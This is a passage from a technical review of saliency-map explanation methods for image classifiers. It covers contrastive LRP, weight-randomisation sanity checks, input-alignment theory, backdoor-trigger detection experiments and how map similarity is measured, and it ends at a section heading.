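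### Subtracting the map of the other classes

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, explained the classes "zebra" and "African elephant" for photographs that contained both animals. The positive-only rule gave almost the same map for both classes, and each map showed both animals. Their remedy, contrastive LRP, computes a second map in which the target's score is spread evenly over all the other classes. It then subtracts this map from the target's map and keeps only the positive remainder:

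$$R_{\text{contrastive}}=\max(0,\;R_{\text{target}}-R_{\text{others}}).$$

The new maps separated the zebras from the elephants. When Gu and colleagues covered a small patch around the highest-scoring pixel, the class's output on AlexNet fell by 0.209 with the new maps and 0.162 with ordinary LRP. On VGG-16 the improvement was slight, from 0.371 with ordinary LRP to 0.384.

Gu and colleagues blamed the original problem on ReLU masks and pooling switches, which determine which units can receive relevance, regardless of the class. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation. The basic rule passes relevance through the same masks and switches, yet its maps change with the class, because those units can still receive relevance in different proportions for different classes.

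Sixt and colleagues also object that subtracting the maps does not stop them from converging. In the two-unit example, the maps after four layers are (0.625, 0.375) and (0.5625, 0.4375), so their difference is only (0.0625, −0.0625). Rescaling for display can make this small difference look as strong as any other map. They similarly argue that, for a variant that introduces negative entries only in the last layer, the maps would become insensitive to the class again if there were more dense layers below it.

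However, the zebra and elephant maps suggest that the loss in VGG-16 was incomplete. If the product had reached rank 1, the subtraction would have left only rounding error, which could not have highlighted the right animal. Ordinary LRP maps from this network therefore contain some information about the class, but too little for a viewer to see.

Subtraction also removes evidence that several classes share. *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (2023) reports that contrastive versions often remove important parts of the target, and sometimes the whole object. A zebra's legs may be good evidence for both "zebra" and "horse", so a contrastive map could omit them even though the network used them. *EVO-LRP* (2025) still subtracts a map for all classes from the map for one class to bring out what is specific to that class.

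### Later replies from LRP's developers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that includes several of LRP's original developers, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomized, and that LRP does well in occlusion tests. They do not dispute that LRP's maps keep much of their structure under this randomization.

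In 2025, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan also wrote LRP as a product of matrices in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, and proved limits on how large attribution scores can become. The limit for the gradient grows with the size of the weights in every layer, but the limit for the αβ family does not depend on the size of the weights. With the positive-only rule, all the scores lie between 0 and 1 if the total relevance at the output is 1. They regard this as robustness to large weights and say it explains LRP's low sensitivity to randomisation.

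Their result is compatible with that of Sixt and colleagues but explains less. It limits how large the scores can be, while the dispute is about where they fall in the picture. Two maps can both have scores between 0 and 1 and still highlight different objects. The convergence to rank 1 that Sixt and colleagues found explains why the pattern does not change.

The theory behind the positive-only rule doesn't justify it either. The derivation starts from a point of zero relevance, which must lie in the same region as the input, where the network acts as a single linear function. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* checked this on a random three-layer network with 1,000 inputs and found that some of the points lay outside the region. Gu and colleagues had already objected that the derivation treats each unit's relevance as equal to its activation, which they argue is true only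 in the last layer.

### Where the loss matters

A converged map, like a guided backpropagation map, can show what the early layers respond to, but not why the network chose one class over another. Sixt and colleagues add that these maps mostly highlight contours, whereas image classifiers rely heavily on texture and may label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

They suggest two reasons why researchers took so long to notice. Without a known correct map, researchers can easily attribute an odd explanation to the network rather than to the explanation method. The standard image collections also usually show one object per picture, so a map that finds the object looks right for whichever class it is supposed to explain.

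For some tasks, the loss may do little harm. Sixt and colleagues give the example of using the positive-only rule to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They argue that local, low-level features are enough to predict the disease, and that the scans contain no conflicting evidence because the whole brain is affected. The map may mark the right tissue even if it carries no information about the last layers.

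This defence depends on knowledge of the disease, and the map does not show whether the network used that tissue in the expected way. If the last layers had learned to treat a shrunken region as evidence of health, a fully converged map would highlight the same region. That might not matter to a doctor looking for abnormal tissue, but a developer checking the network would miss the fault. The risk is greater when a picture contains evidence for several classes, as in the photographs of zebras and elephants.

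## How much a faithful map should change when weights are randomised

Sarpong and Commey give the usual standard for the weight-randomisation test, which is that the map "should change substantially". Binder and colleagues argue that this is too much to expect when only the upper layers are random. They started from a conflict between two kinds of test. Maps from guided backpropagation and several LRP rules changed little under cascading randomisation, yet did better than gradient-based maps in an occlusion test. Their explanation is that cascading randomisation leaves part of the network's behaviour in place, so a faithful map should keep part of its pattern.

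### Pixels that the lower layers ignore

At any step of a cascade, one can write the network as

$$f(x)=g(\phi(x)),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the lower layers, which still have their trained weights, and $g$ for the upper layers, which have random ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, changing that pixel can't affect $f$, whatever $g$ does with the output of $\phi$. A faithful map must then give the pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation.

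Binder and colleagues kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomised the rest five times. They used a composite LRP rule to explain the classes "tench", "golf ball" and "church" for one photograph each. The outline of the fish, the contours of the fingers, the flagstick and the ball stood out before and after randomisation, while the lake, the skin and the grass had little relevance in either case. The lake and the grass also had low relevance when they explained the summed activations of layer 12 instead of a class score, so the intact layers had largely determined which regions could be relevant.

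How much similarity this produces depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. Suppose 80% of the pixels score zero in both maps, and the scores of the other 20% are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0. The expected correlation between the maps is 0 with signs and about 0.58 without them. A moderate similarity between unsigned maps could therefore come entirely from pixels that the network ignores. A similarity close to 1 would require the maps to agree on the pixels that the network uses as well.

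The argument is conclusive only for pixels to which $\phi$ does not respond at all, and these may be rare. Spiridonov and colleagues' decoders recovered nearly as much of the input from trained VGG-16 layers as from random ones, so a region that looks blank in a map may still affect the activations. If $\phi$ responds weakly to a patch of grass, a random $g$ could amplify that response.

*FedXCrop* reports that SmoothGrad's leaf-disease maps before and after the classifier layer was randomised had a correlation of 0.75, which it attributes to low-level image structure. Some of that similarity may be faithful, because the layers below the classifier were still trained and still insensitive to parts of the leaf. But Grad-CAM's correlation fell to 0.39 with the same trained layers, so those layers do not keep every map's correlation at 0.75.

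A control could help separate the two influences. *GNN-VIEW* compares maps from a trained network with maps from random networks, and the random networks' maps with each other. One could do the same within a cascade by keeping the lower layers fixed and randomising the upper ones several times. If maps from two of the resulting networks were as similar to each other as to the original map, the trained upper layers would have had no visible effect on the original.

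### Skip connections

Binder and colleagues' second argument applies to networks such as ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. A block in such a network passes its input through layers with weights, then adds the result to a copy of the input carried forward by a skip connection. Randomising one of the block's layers does not change the copy.

In one experiment, researchers randomised one convolutional layer at a time, one from each of the network's four stages, and plotted the scores of all 1,000 classes before and after. For the three photographs they used, the old and new scores were clearly correlated. If a score hardly changes, a faithful explanation of it should hardly change either.

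LRP let them split the map into the relevance that passed through each path. For a layer in the last block, the part from the skip connection stayed practically the same. The part from the weighted path changed a great deal, but it was weaker, so the whole map looked much as before. They describe this with a simplified model,

$$\hat f(x;\theta_R)=A(x;\theta_R)+B(x),$$

where $\theta_R$ stands for the randomised weights. If the explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations, the map also has a part that depends on $\theta_R$ and a part that does not. Suppose that for two pixels the constant part is (6, 2), and that the other part changes from (1, 0) to (−1, 1). The whole map goes from (7, 2) to (5, 3), and the cosine between the two is 0.97, although the randomised part has changed completely.

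This is a good reason not to expect a new map when only one layer inside a block is random. The reason is weaker for a cascade, because every layer above the block is already random when the cascade reaches it. The copied features are still intact, but random weights then turn them into class scores, so $B$ changes along with $A$.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) ran cascades on VGG-16 and on ResNet-18, which has skip connections. Randomising the top layer alone cut accuracy on ImageNet to about 0.001, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes. A map that stays the same at that step can't be tracking the network's ability to tell classes apart.

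### Strongly activated channels

The third argument covers any ReLU network. A unit's contribution to the next layer is its activation times a weight. If some units in the last intact layer are much more active than others, and the new weights are all of similar size, the most active units should tend to contribute most. Binder and colleagues conclude that the regions containing these units will dominate the map before and after randomisation.

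They state the tendency as a theorem about a single unit in the next layer. Let $X_L$ be a group of large activations and $X_S$ a group of small ones, with every member of $X_L$ at least $K$ times as large as any member of $X_S$. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0. Write $L$ and $S$ for the two groups' summed contributions. Then, according to the theorem, the probability that $0<L\le S$ is

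$$P(Z\ge K)=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{K}{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}},$$

where $Z$ follows a Cauchy distribution with scale $\gamma$, and $|X_S|$ and $|X_L|$ are the numbers of units in the groups. The Cauchy distribution appears because $L$ and $S$ are independent normal variables with mean 0, and the ratio of two such variables is a Cauchy variable. For groups of equal size and activations five times larger, $\gamma=1$ and $K=5$, so the formula gives 0.063.

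The formula gives a conditional probability, though the published version describes it as the probability that both inequalities hold. In the supplementary proof, Binder and colleagues assume that $L$ is positive and then find the probability that $S$ is at least as large. Since $L$ is positive in half of all draws, the probability that both inequalities hold is half the formula's value, or 0.031. The formula is also an upper bound, which is exact only if all activations within each group are equal and activations in different groups differ by exactly the factor $K$.

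The error makes the theorem more conservative than necessary, but neither version gives the most useful probability for a map that drops signs. In such a map, the small group overtakes the large one whenever its contribution has the larger absolute value. The table gives all three probabilities for activations that differ by exactly a factor of five.

| | Equal groups | Ten times as many weak units |
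|---|---|---|
| $S\ge L$, given that $L$ is positive | 0.063 | 0.18 |
| $0<L\le S$ | 0.031 | 0.09 |
| $S$ is larger in size than $L$ | 0.126 | 0.36 |

With groups of equal size, the strong units dominate in about seven draws out of eight. With ten times as many weak units, the strong units dominate in fewer than two out of three. But a viewer may judge a region by its average brightness, and for average contributions the ratio of group sizes in $\gamma$ is inverted. The 0.18 then becomes 0.02, so a small, strongly active region would usually still look brighter.

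To examine real activations, Binder and colleagues averaged activation statistics over 1,000 ImageNet photographs for three trained networks. They compared the most active 5% to 15% of units in a layer with the least active 10% to 50%. In some layers of ResNet-50, the probability from the formula was almost zero because so many units were off. It approached 0.3 in some early layers of EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier. The tendency is real, but its strength varies a good deal between layers.

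### From activations to maps

A theorem about random weights can't establish that the highly active units also dominated the original map, because trained weights are not random draws. Training can give a very active unit a small weight. In the small network with three hidden units, the activations for the input (2, 1) are 1, 0 and 3. The units originally contribute 2, 0 and −1.5 to the output, so the first contributes most. With the random output weights (1, −2, −3), they contribute 1, 0 and −9. The explanation changes because the third unit, which is the most active, now dominates, as the theorem suggests.

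The theorem also doesn't cover signs. If only the last layer is randomised, its new weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so a strong unit that supported the class is now as likely to count against it as for it. Gradient times input depends linearly on those weights, so the new map's expected correlation with the old one is about zero if the comparison keeps signs. This matches Adebayo and colleagues' results for gradient times input and integrated gradients, whose maps stayed highly correlated with the originals when signs were ignored but not when they were kept. Binder and colleagues agree that the test is most misleading for unsigned scores.

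They found that in a network with no positive biases, an additive explanation of a positive score has a positive total in every layer, even when the weights are random. But individual pixels can still change sign.

To get from contributions to map scores, Binder and colleagues must also show that when two inputs feed a unit, the one with the larger positive contribution receives the larger score. They prove this for gradient times input, for a version of LRP that includes the positive-only rule, and for Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs. They don't prove it for the plain gradient, because the derivative with respect to a unit in the last intact layer contains that unit's weight but not its activation. Random weights should therefore make the derivative random, however active the unit was.

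How much a faithful map should change depends on what it is meant to show. A map of contributions should keep some of its unsigned pattern if very active units continue to contribute most. There is less reason to expect this of a map of slopes, although it should still leave out pixels that don't affect the lower layers. Some of the change in a slope map may be noise, however. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomisation makes the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, and notes that the effect depends on how the new weights are drawn.

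Guided backpropagation does not multiply by activations either, and the proof does not cover it. Binder and colleagues regard its stable maps as consistent with their theorem, but Nie and colleagues' analysis of image recovery explains the stability more directly.

### What the arguments do not excuse

The theorem applies to the positive-only rule, but it can't explain maps that are almost identical. Two random draws of the last layer's weights, applied to the same activations, give two sets of relevance scores for the units below. If many of those units matter, the cosine between the two sets is about $1/\pi$, or 0.32, whether the activations are nearly equal or very uneven. The pixel maps can be much more similar than that only if the lower layers make the two signals more alike, as Sixt and colleagues found in VGG-16.

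Sixt and colleagues also found the problem without randomising any weights. Two classes of a trained network correspond to different functions $g$ on the same $\phi$, so by Binder and colleagues' argument their maps should agree on the pixels that $\phi$ ignores. That would justify similar backgrounds in the maps for "zebra" and "African elephant", but not the same map for both when both animals are in the photograph and the network can tell them apart.

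The arguments about intact layers don't cover a completely random network, where only the input image is left intact. But the activation argument can be applied to pixels too, since bright pixels will tend to dominate a map that multiplies by the input. Adebayo and colleagues gave this explanation for why such maps still look like the image, and they considered it a reason for caution. Binder and colleagues would add that a bright pixel may really contribute more to the random network's output. Both points can be true, because a map that accurately explains a random network may still be useless to someone who can't tell it from a map for a trained one.

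Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the network's predictions, and so also the explanation. But they object to ranking methods by how much the map changes, partly because they proved that pure noise can score very well on SSIM. They would use the test only to decide whether randomisation has any effect at all. A method can fail even this standard when a single layer is randomised, since guided backpropagation's maps for VGG-16 stayed the same when Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer. If the whole network is randomised, almost any method passes, and the maps from every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree.

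Researchers could address the objections more directly by comparing maps only at pixels that the intact layers respond to, or by first removing the relevance that passes through skip connections. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would have to adapt such corrections to each architecture, whereas the original test works for any network.

### Starting from the bottom

Another possible remedy is to randomise the lowest layer first and work upwards, which destroys the strong activations at once. Hedström and colleagues compared both orders on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Every method's maps changed more when randomisation started at the bottom, and the SSIM fell faster. Maps from the positive-only rule and guided backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected in the usual order, now changed clearly. But the ranking of the methods changed only slightly.

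They also used LRP to explain the output of an intermediate layer. Randomising the first layer changed this explanation, but randomising the last layer could not, because it lies above the intermediate layer. When they explained the network's final output, randomising either layer changed the explanation, and the first layer had the larger effect. This supports the claim that a randomisation cascade from the top leaves much of the lower layers' processing in place.

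Accuracy fell to chance after one step in either order, so the last layer is no less necessary to the prediction than the first. Starting at the bottom makes the test easier for guided backpropagation because it responds to the layers randomised first. Bottom-up randomisation is a sensible test of whether a map depends on the trained features, but it can't show whether the map also depends on how the last layers use them, because those features are gone before the last layers are randomised.

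### When a random network also finds the object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) raise a different objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An MNIST image contains only a single digit, so a trained network has to use the digit, and a random network can hardly respond to anything else. A method that highlights the digit for both networks may therefore be right both times. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar effect in ImageNet, where many photographs show one centred object.

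*A Random CNN Sees Objects* (Cao and Wu, 2021) provides independent evidence that random networks respond to objects. Cao and Wu added up all the channels in the last layer of ResNet-50 before its final averaging step, and marked the positions with above-average totals as the object. They drew a box around those positions and counted the prediction as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. They also tried class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM that weights each channel by its output weight for the class.

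| Source of the box | ImageNet | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Summed channels, trained network | 51.9% | 44.8% |
| Summed channels, random network | 48.2% | 41.8% |
| CAM, trained network | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| CAM, random network | 33.8% | 26.0% |
| The whole picture | 38.8% | 19.1% |

For the summed channels, random weights were almost as good as trained ones. Cao and Wu suggest that backgrounds have less texture than objects, so ReLUs are more likely to switch off there as the signal passes through more layers. Consistent with this, accuracy fell when they removed layers or replaced the ReLUs with a function that does not cut off negative values. With random weights, accuracy also depended on the architecture. Inception v3, which Adebayo and colleagues used for photographs, reached 52.2% on ImageNet, but VGG-16 reached only 40.8%, barely better than drawing a box around the whole picture.

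The CAM results limit how far this supports Yona and Greenfeld. In ResNet-50, CAM divides a class score exactly among the positions in the last layer, apart from a constant, so it accurately shows where the score comes from. In the random network, CAM became much less accurate at locating the object. On ImageNet it found the object less often than a box around the whole picture did, and on the bird photographs only somewhat more often. This is probably because random output weights often make the object lower the class score. A random network can therefore respond mainly to an object even when a map of its class score doesn't highlight that object. Summed channels leave out the output weights, so they are a better guide to what the features respond to than to what an explanation of the score should show.

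### The causal version of the objection

Yona and Greenfeld express their objection as a causal graph with four variables: the task, the picture, the network and the saliency map. The task affects the picture, because it determines which pictures appear. It also affects the network, because training depends on it. The picture and the network then both affect the map. This leaves an indirect path from the network back to the task, and from there through the picture to the map, which they regard as a source of confounding. Their solution is to make the task explicit and average over tasks:

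$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\Pr(T=t\mid X=x).$$

Here $S(x;M_t)$ is the map of picture $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, $S(x;M')$ is the map for a random network, and the last factor is the probability of each task given the picture. If $\Lambda(x)$ is not zero, training affects the map.

"Confounding" is a questionable name for the problem, because the weight test compares two networks on the same picture, which already blocks the indirect path through the picture. Training may still affect the map more in some tasks than in others, so a result from MNIST may not hold elsewhere. That is a fair objection to generalising the result, but it doesn't make the original comparison invalid.

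The averaging also makes the test easy to pass. Yona and Greenfeld combine ordinary digit recognition with an equally likely second task, in which half of the digits are missing their bottom half and the network has to detect which ones. Only half of the second task's pictures are complete, so a complete digit has a two-thirds probability of coming from the ordinary task and a one-third probability of coming from the second. If guided backpropagation's map changes only in the second task, the average change is still not zero. A method can therefore pass by responding to training in a single task.

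### Tasks with something to ignore

In the half-digit task, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for the trained and random networks, even for complete digits. Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which part of the picture was irrelevant, so they knew roughly which areas a correct map should highlight.

One experiment used MNIST digits with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added to each. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, and both were right 99% of the time on new pictures. For the same picture, the gradient and guided maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. The random network's maps looked different from both.

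The last task used pairs of small photographs placed in random positions. One came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct answer was always the class of the photograph from the first group. Yona and Greenfeld took a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further until it was right about 77% of the time. In an example with an espresso and a baboon, its gradient and guided maps highlighted only the espresso. Maps from a random ResNet-18 and from the ResNet-18 without the extra training highlighted both photographs.

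These results are strong evidence against the claim that guided backpropagation is no better than an edge detector, because an edge detector would have outlined both the espresso and the baboon. They also show a practical use for guided maps, which might reveal that a network meant to read digits had learned to rely on the added shapes.

Yona and Greenfeld only compared example pictures by eye, without a similarity score. Their comparison can show that a map has moved from one object to another, but not whether the gradient or guided backpropagation responds more strongly. They concede that the test may be too weak to separate existing methods, since both methods passed.

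The experiments also change too many layers at once to show that guided backpropagation reflects the final decision. A random network differs from a trained one in every layer, and the digit and shape networks could have learned different convolutional filters. If the shape network's filters hardly respond to digits, the digit will fade from its guided map even if the last layers have no influence on it, as Nie and colleagues' account of trained filters predicts.

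A network with shared convolutional layers and two outputs, one for the digit and one for the shape, would distinguish between these explanations. Both outputs would depend on the same masks and filters, so if the guided maps matched the chosen output, that information would have to come from the layers above. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a similar experiment with fixed masks and switches, and the guided maps barely changed.

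## The case for reading insensitive maps as the input information a network uses

Guided maps change with the task a network was trained for, but hardly at all with the unit being explained. In March 2025, Zheng, Sang and Xu proposed an interpretation that fits both results. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, their paper with the weight-deletion experiment on VGG-16, argues that maps from guided backpropagation, RectGrad and positive-only LRP show the input information that reaches the decision, rather than importance scores.

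If a photograph contains zebras and an elephant, and the network responds to both, a map of the input information the network uses should show both animals. Such a map would be useful for seeing what the network took from the photograph, but not for finding which pixels raised the zebra score.

RectGrad is closely related to guided backpropagation. For a unit with activation $a$ and an arriving signal $s$, it passes the signal down only if $a\,s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) shows that with $\tau=0$, RectGrad gives the guided backpropagation map multiplied by the input, with negative scores set to zero at the end. A higher threshold also discards units that contribute little.

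### How dropping negative terms turns a map towards the input

Zheng and colleagues measure input alignment, the cosine between a map $m$ and the input $x$:

$$\cos(m,x)=\frac{m\cdot x}{\lVert m\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}.$$

When a backward pass crosses a layer, it adds up the layer's weight vectors, each multiplied by the signal at its unit, so $m=\sum_i s_iw_i$. Taking the product with the input gives

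$$m\cdot x=\sum_i s_i\,(w_i\cdot x).$$

Ignoring the bias, $w_i\cdot x$ is the number that unit $i$ computed in the forward pass. A term is positive if the signal and this number have the same sign, and negative if their signs differ. The negative filtering rule discards the negative terms. Guided backpropagation follows this rule by keeping only units that were active and received a positive signal. The positive-only rule filters individual connections instead. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so removing the negative weights leaves no negative contributions.

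A two-dimensional example shows the effect. If the input is an arrow pointing straight up, (0, 1), the weight vectors of the active units lie above the horizontal line through its base. Suppose there are two, (1, 1) and (−1, 1), with signals of 1 and −1. The gradient subtracts the second vector, which flips it below the line, and the result is (2, 0), at right angles to the input. Guided backpropagation keeps only (1, 1), whose cosine with the input is 0.71. If both signals are 1, the horizontal parts cancel and the sum is (0, 2), which points in the same direction as the input.

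For a class with the opposite signals, −1 and 1, the guided map is (−1, 1). It is just as well aligned with the input but at right angles to the first class's map. Alignment with the input ensures that two maps are similar only when the alignment is strong. If two maps each have a cosine of $c$ with the input, the cosine between them can be as low as $2c^2-1$. When $c$ is 0.99, the cosine between the maps is at least 0.96. When $c$ is 0.9, it is at least 0.62, and when $c$ is 0.7, it can be as low as −0.02.

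Zheng and colleagues use alignment to explain why maps change little when weights are randomised. If filtering turns the signal towards a layer's own activations regardless of what came from above, then replacing the weights above that layer has little effect on the signal passed to the layers below.

### Two theorems about idealised weights

One theorem assumes that the weights are isotropic, meaning their distribution is the same in every direction. The active weight vectors then surround the input evenly, so the filtered sum points in the input's direction, as in Nie and colleagues' proof of image recovery.

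The other theorem assumes that the weight vectors are orthogonal and of equal length. It needs no random draw and no large number of filters. With vectors of length 1, the alignment becomes

$$\cos(m,x)=\frac{\sum_i s_i\,(w_i\cdot x)}{\lVert x\rVert\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}}.$$

Removing a negative term increases the numerator of the alignment and decreases its denominator. Suppose that three orthogonal vectors span the whole input space, the three units compute 2, 1 and 1, and the signals are 1, 1 and −1. The alignment is 0.47 with all three terms and 0.87 without the third.

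This argument depends on the weight vectors being orthogonal. With the input (0, 1) again, but weight vectors (3, 2) and (3, 1) and signals 1 and −1, the gradient is (0, 1). It aligns perfectly with the input because subtracting the second vector cancels the horizontal component of the first. Filtering leaves (3, 2) and lowers the alignment to 0.55. Trained filters can overlap in this way, and many layers have too many filters for all of them to be orthogonal. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters with 27 weights each, so at most 27 can be mutually orthogonal.

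So neither theorem guarantees alignment in a trained network, and trained networks do align less than the idealised ones. The reading depends on this weaker alignment, because with perfect alignment at every layer a map would just reproduce the photograph, regardless of what the network had learned to ignore.

The cosine can also make alignment look stronger than it is. Two long lists of independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, because neither contains a negative number. *qZACH-ViT* also warns, based on its randomisation test, that cosine alone is unreliable for smooth, non-negative maps. An alignment score for a non-negative map therefore needs a baseline, such as the map's cosine with an unrelated photograph.

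### Tests against the earlier theories

Zheng and colleagues used Gaussian, ring-shaped and uniform distributions of random weights to test their account against Nie and colleagues' theorem, which covers only the Gaussian case. The isotropic theorem requires only that the directions of the weights be evenly spread, as they are in a ring. The uniform distribution doesn't meet this requirement, because weights drawn independently between −1 and 1 fill a square, which extends farther towards its corners. The effect is small, though. For an input of (2, 1), the average of the active weight vectors points in the direction (11, 4), and the cosine between the two is 0.993.

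Deleting weights should have a different effect from randomising them. Randomised weights still provide many active vectors on all sides of the input, so the components perpendicular to the input can cancel, leaving a sum that aligns with it. After deletion, only a few vectors remain, and their perpendicular components no longer cancel. This would explain why the maps from VGG-16 lost much of their content when Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the upper weights, but not when they randomised them. Zheng and colleagues count this result as evidence against the rank-1 theorem of Sixt and colleagues, although the theorem does not rule it out.

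They also compared the strongest tenth of activations with the weakest tenth. Binder and colleagues argue that the most active units keep a map stable because they continue to dominate after randomisation. If so, the weakest units should do little to keep it stable. If the alignment account is right, they should still help, because the weight vector of even a barely active unit lies on the same side as the input.

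How much the strong filters help depends on the number of filters. Suppose filters of equal length are spread evenly around a circle. The strongest tenth of the active ones lie within 9° of the input, and the weakest tenth lie 81° to 90° from it on either side. Each group adds up to a vector pointing straight at the input, but a strong filter contributes on average 0.996 of its length in that direction and a weak one only 0.078. If the filters were placed randomly, the weak group would need far more members before their sideways parts cancelled well enough to show the same picture. The two explanations are compatible, since strong filters can dominate a map while alignment determines what they show together.

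Zheng and colleagues conclude that their theory predicts behaviour that earlier theories do not cover. Its main advantage is that one mechanism covers guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the positive-only rule, whereas each earlier theory covers only some of them.

### Feeding the map back into the network

If a map shows the information a network used to make a decision, the network might reach the same decision from the map alone. Zheng and colleagues tested this by giving a network trained on CIFAR-10 the map as input and comparing its response with its response to the full image. They call this measure key information sufficiency.

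The network's decision stayed the same for some pictures and changed considerably for others. Zheng and colleagues infer that the information in a map can determine a decision either directly or only with the rest of the picture as context. They also report that which of these a network relies on correlates with how well it generalises to new pictures.

They then used backdoors to plant the information that decides the network's answer themselves. A backdoor is a hidden trigger added to some training pictures so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. They used four kinds, all of which succeeded more than 99% of the time, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 91% and 94%. For each kind, they sampled 5,000 clean pictures and 5,000 with the trigger.

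The maps highlighted the trigger for all four attacks, but the results differed in the feedback test, where the network received only the map. BadNet teaches the network a feature that never occurs in normal pictures, and Dynamic does the same but varies the feature's position. For both, the map alone was enough to reproduce the decision. InputAware makes a trigger that works only in the picture it was made for, and WaNet distorts the existing picture instead of adding anything. For these two, the decision usually changed. Zheng and colleagues point out that most earlier tests of saliency maps with backdoors used variants of BadNet, so those tests covered only features that need no context.

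The backdoor experiment is good evidence that the maps can reveal something the network learned, since we wouldn't expect an untrained network to favour the trigger. The feedback test is weaker evidence of faithfulness. The unaltered photograph would pass it perfectly, because the network would receive its original input and give its original answer. A method can therefore improve its result by copying more of the picture, including parts the network doesn't need. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a map's unusual colours and contrasts could change the decision even if no important information were missing.

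### Stable maps that do well when pixels are removed

Pixel removal gives the opposite result for a plain copy of the photograph. *Hidden Monotonicity* replaced pixels with the image's mean, starting with the highest-scored, and measured how far the class score fell over the first 20% of pixels. The table lists these drops alongside the rank correlations from the paper's randomisation of VGG-16's last three layers.

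| Map | Pixel-removal score (higher is better) | Rank correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 2.30 | not measured |
| SplitLRP, at an early layer | 2.29 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.85 | 0.10 |
| DeconvNet | 1.72 | 1.00 |
| Random order | 1.59 | |
| True outline of the object, filled in | 1.05 | |
| The photograph itself | 0.62 | |

SplitLRP rewrites a trained network as the difference between two networks with no negative weights and applies an LRP rule to them. Randomizing the last three layers lowered its map's SSIM to 0.47 but left the ranking of positions almost unchanged. SplitLRP still did better at pixel removal than integrated gradients, whose ranking changed almost completely.

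Zheng and colleagues' reading explains this combination. The map marks edges and textures that the lower layers respond to, and removing them takes away information the upper layers need for any class. The predicted class's score then falls even if the map doesn't show how the upper layers use that information. In a photograph with one main object, most of what the network uses probably supports the predicted class. But in the zebra photograph, removing the elephant might raise the zebra score.

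Resembling the input is not enough for a map to do well, since ranking pixels by their values in the photograph did much worse than a random order. Guided maps must therefore do well because of what they leave out. But scattered pixels also have an advantage in this test. Random removal lowered the score more than removal based on the object's true outline, probably because scattered gaps damage textures across the whole picture. Guided maps consist largely of fine edges, so they may have part of the same advantage.

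### Which class the information supports

Zheng and colleagues concede that such a map does not show which class the information supports. The earlier paper *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* claims that RectGrad's maps do respond to the class. It argues that the theorem about image recovery does not apply to RectGrad, which violates two of the theorem's assumptions, and it presents tests with adversarially altered pictures as evidence.

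Later comparisons contradict that claim. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) compared maps for different outputs on the same picture and found that those from RectGrad and the positive-only rule were very similar across outputs, as similar as those from guided backpropagation. Sixt and colleagues also list RectGrad among the methods whose maps don't depend on the later layers. The two kinds of test may disagree because an adversarial alteration changes the picture and therefore the activations throughout the network, so a map can change with those activations without depending on the class at all. Comparing maps for two classes on one unaltered picture removes that possibility.

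A defender could reply that the method still uses the later weights, even if the finished map doesn't show them. *Playing the network backward* (2026) supports the claim that the method uses them. The paper treats an LRP map as a summary of many paths from the output back to the pixels, and measures the distance between the path distributions of the trained and randomised networks. The distance was already large when only the top layer was random, although some maps kept much of their structure even after the whole network was randomised. The paper still concludes that "the map-level failure stands".

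The large distance between the path distributions is less informative than it looks. Every path passes through the top layer, so if random weights change the first step of each path, the distributions must differ even if all the later steps are unchanged. This difference disappears when the paths are added up, so it doesn't help someone who sees only the map.

A map conditioned on the picture can still carry information about the class. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) also start from the masks and switches that a picture sets. With these fixed, the network acts as a linear function of the picture, whose weights for one class score are the gradient. They soften the masks in the backward pass instead of dropping negative signals, so a unit just below zero still passes part of its signal. They then add the resulting pattern to the picture,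 recompute the pattern and repeat, usually five times.

With ten steps and "ostrich" as the target, necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that contained no ostrich. The patterns were clear and changed with the target class, so a map can be readable without being aligned with the input. But these patterns show what would make the network classify a photograph as an ostrich. They can't show ostrich evidence that the network used, because the photographs contained none. Zheng and colleagues' maps are meant to show information already in the picture, so they can expose a backdoor trigger but can't show what would have changed the answer.

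## How the change in a map is measured

The result of a randomisation test depends partly on how researchers compare the maps from before and after randomisation. In the VGG-16 experiment of *Hidden Monotonicity*, SplitLRP's two maps had a rank correlation of 1.00, which indicates no change, but an SSIM of 0.47, which indicates considerable change. The main disputes are about whether the comparison should keep the signs of the attribution scores and how it should treat noise.

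### Maps with the same sizes and opposite signs

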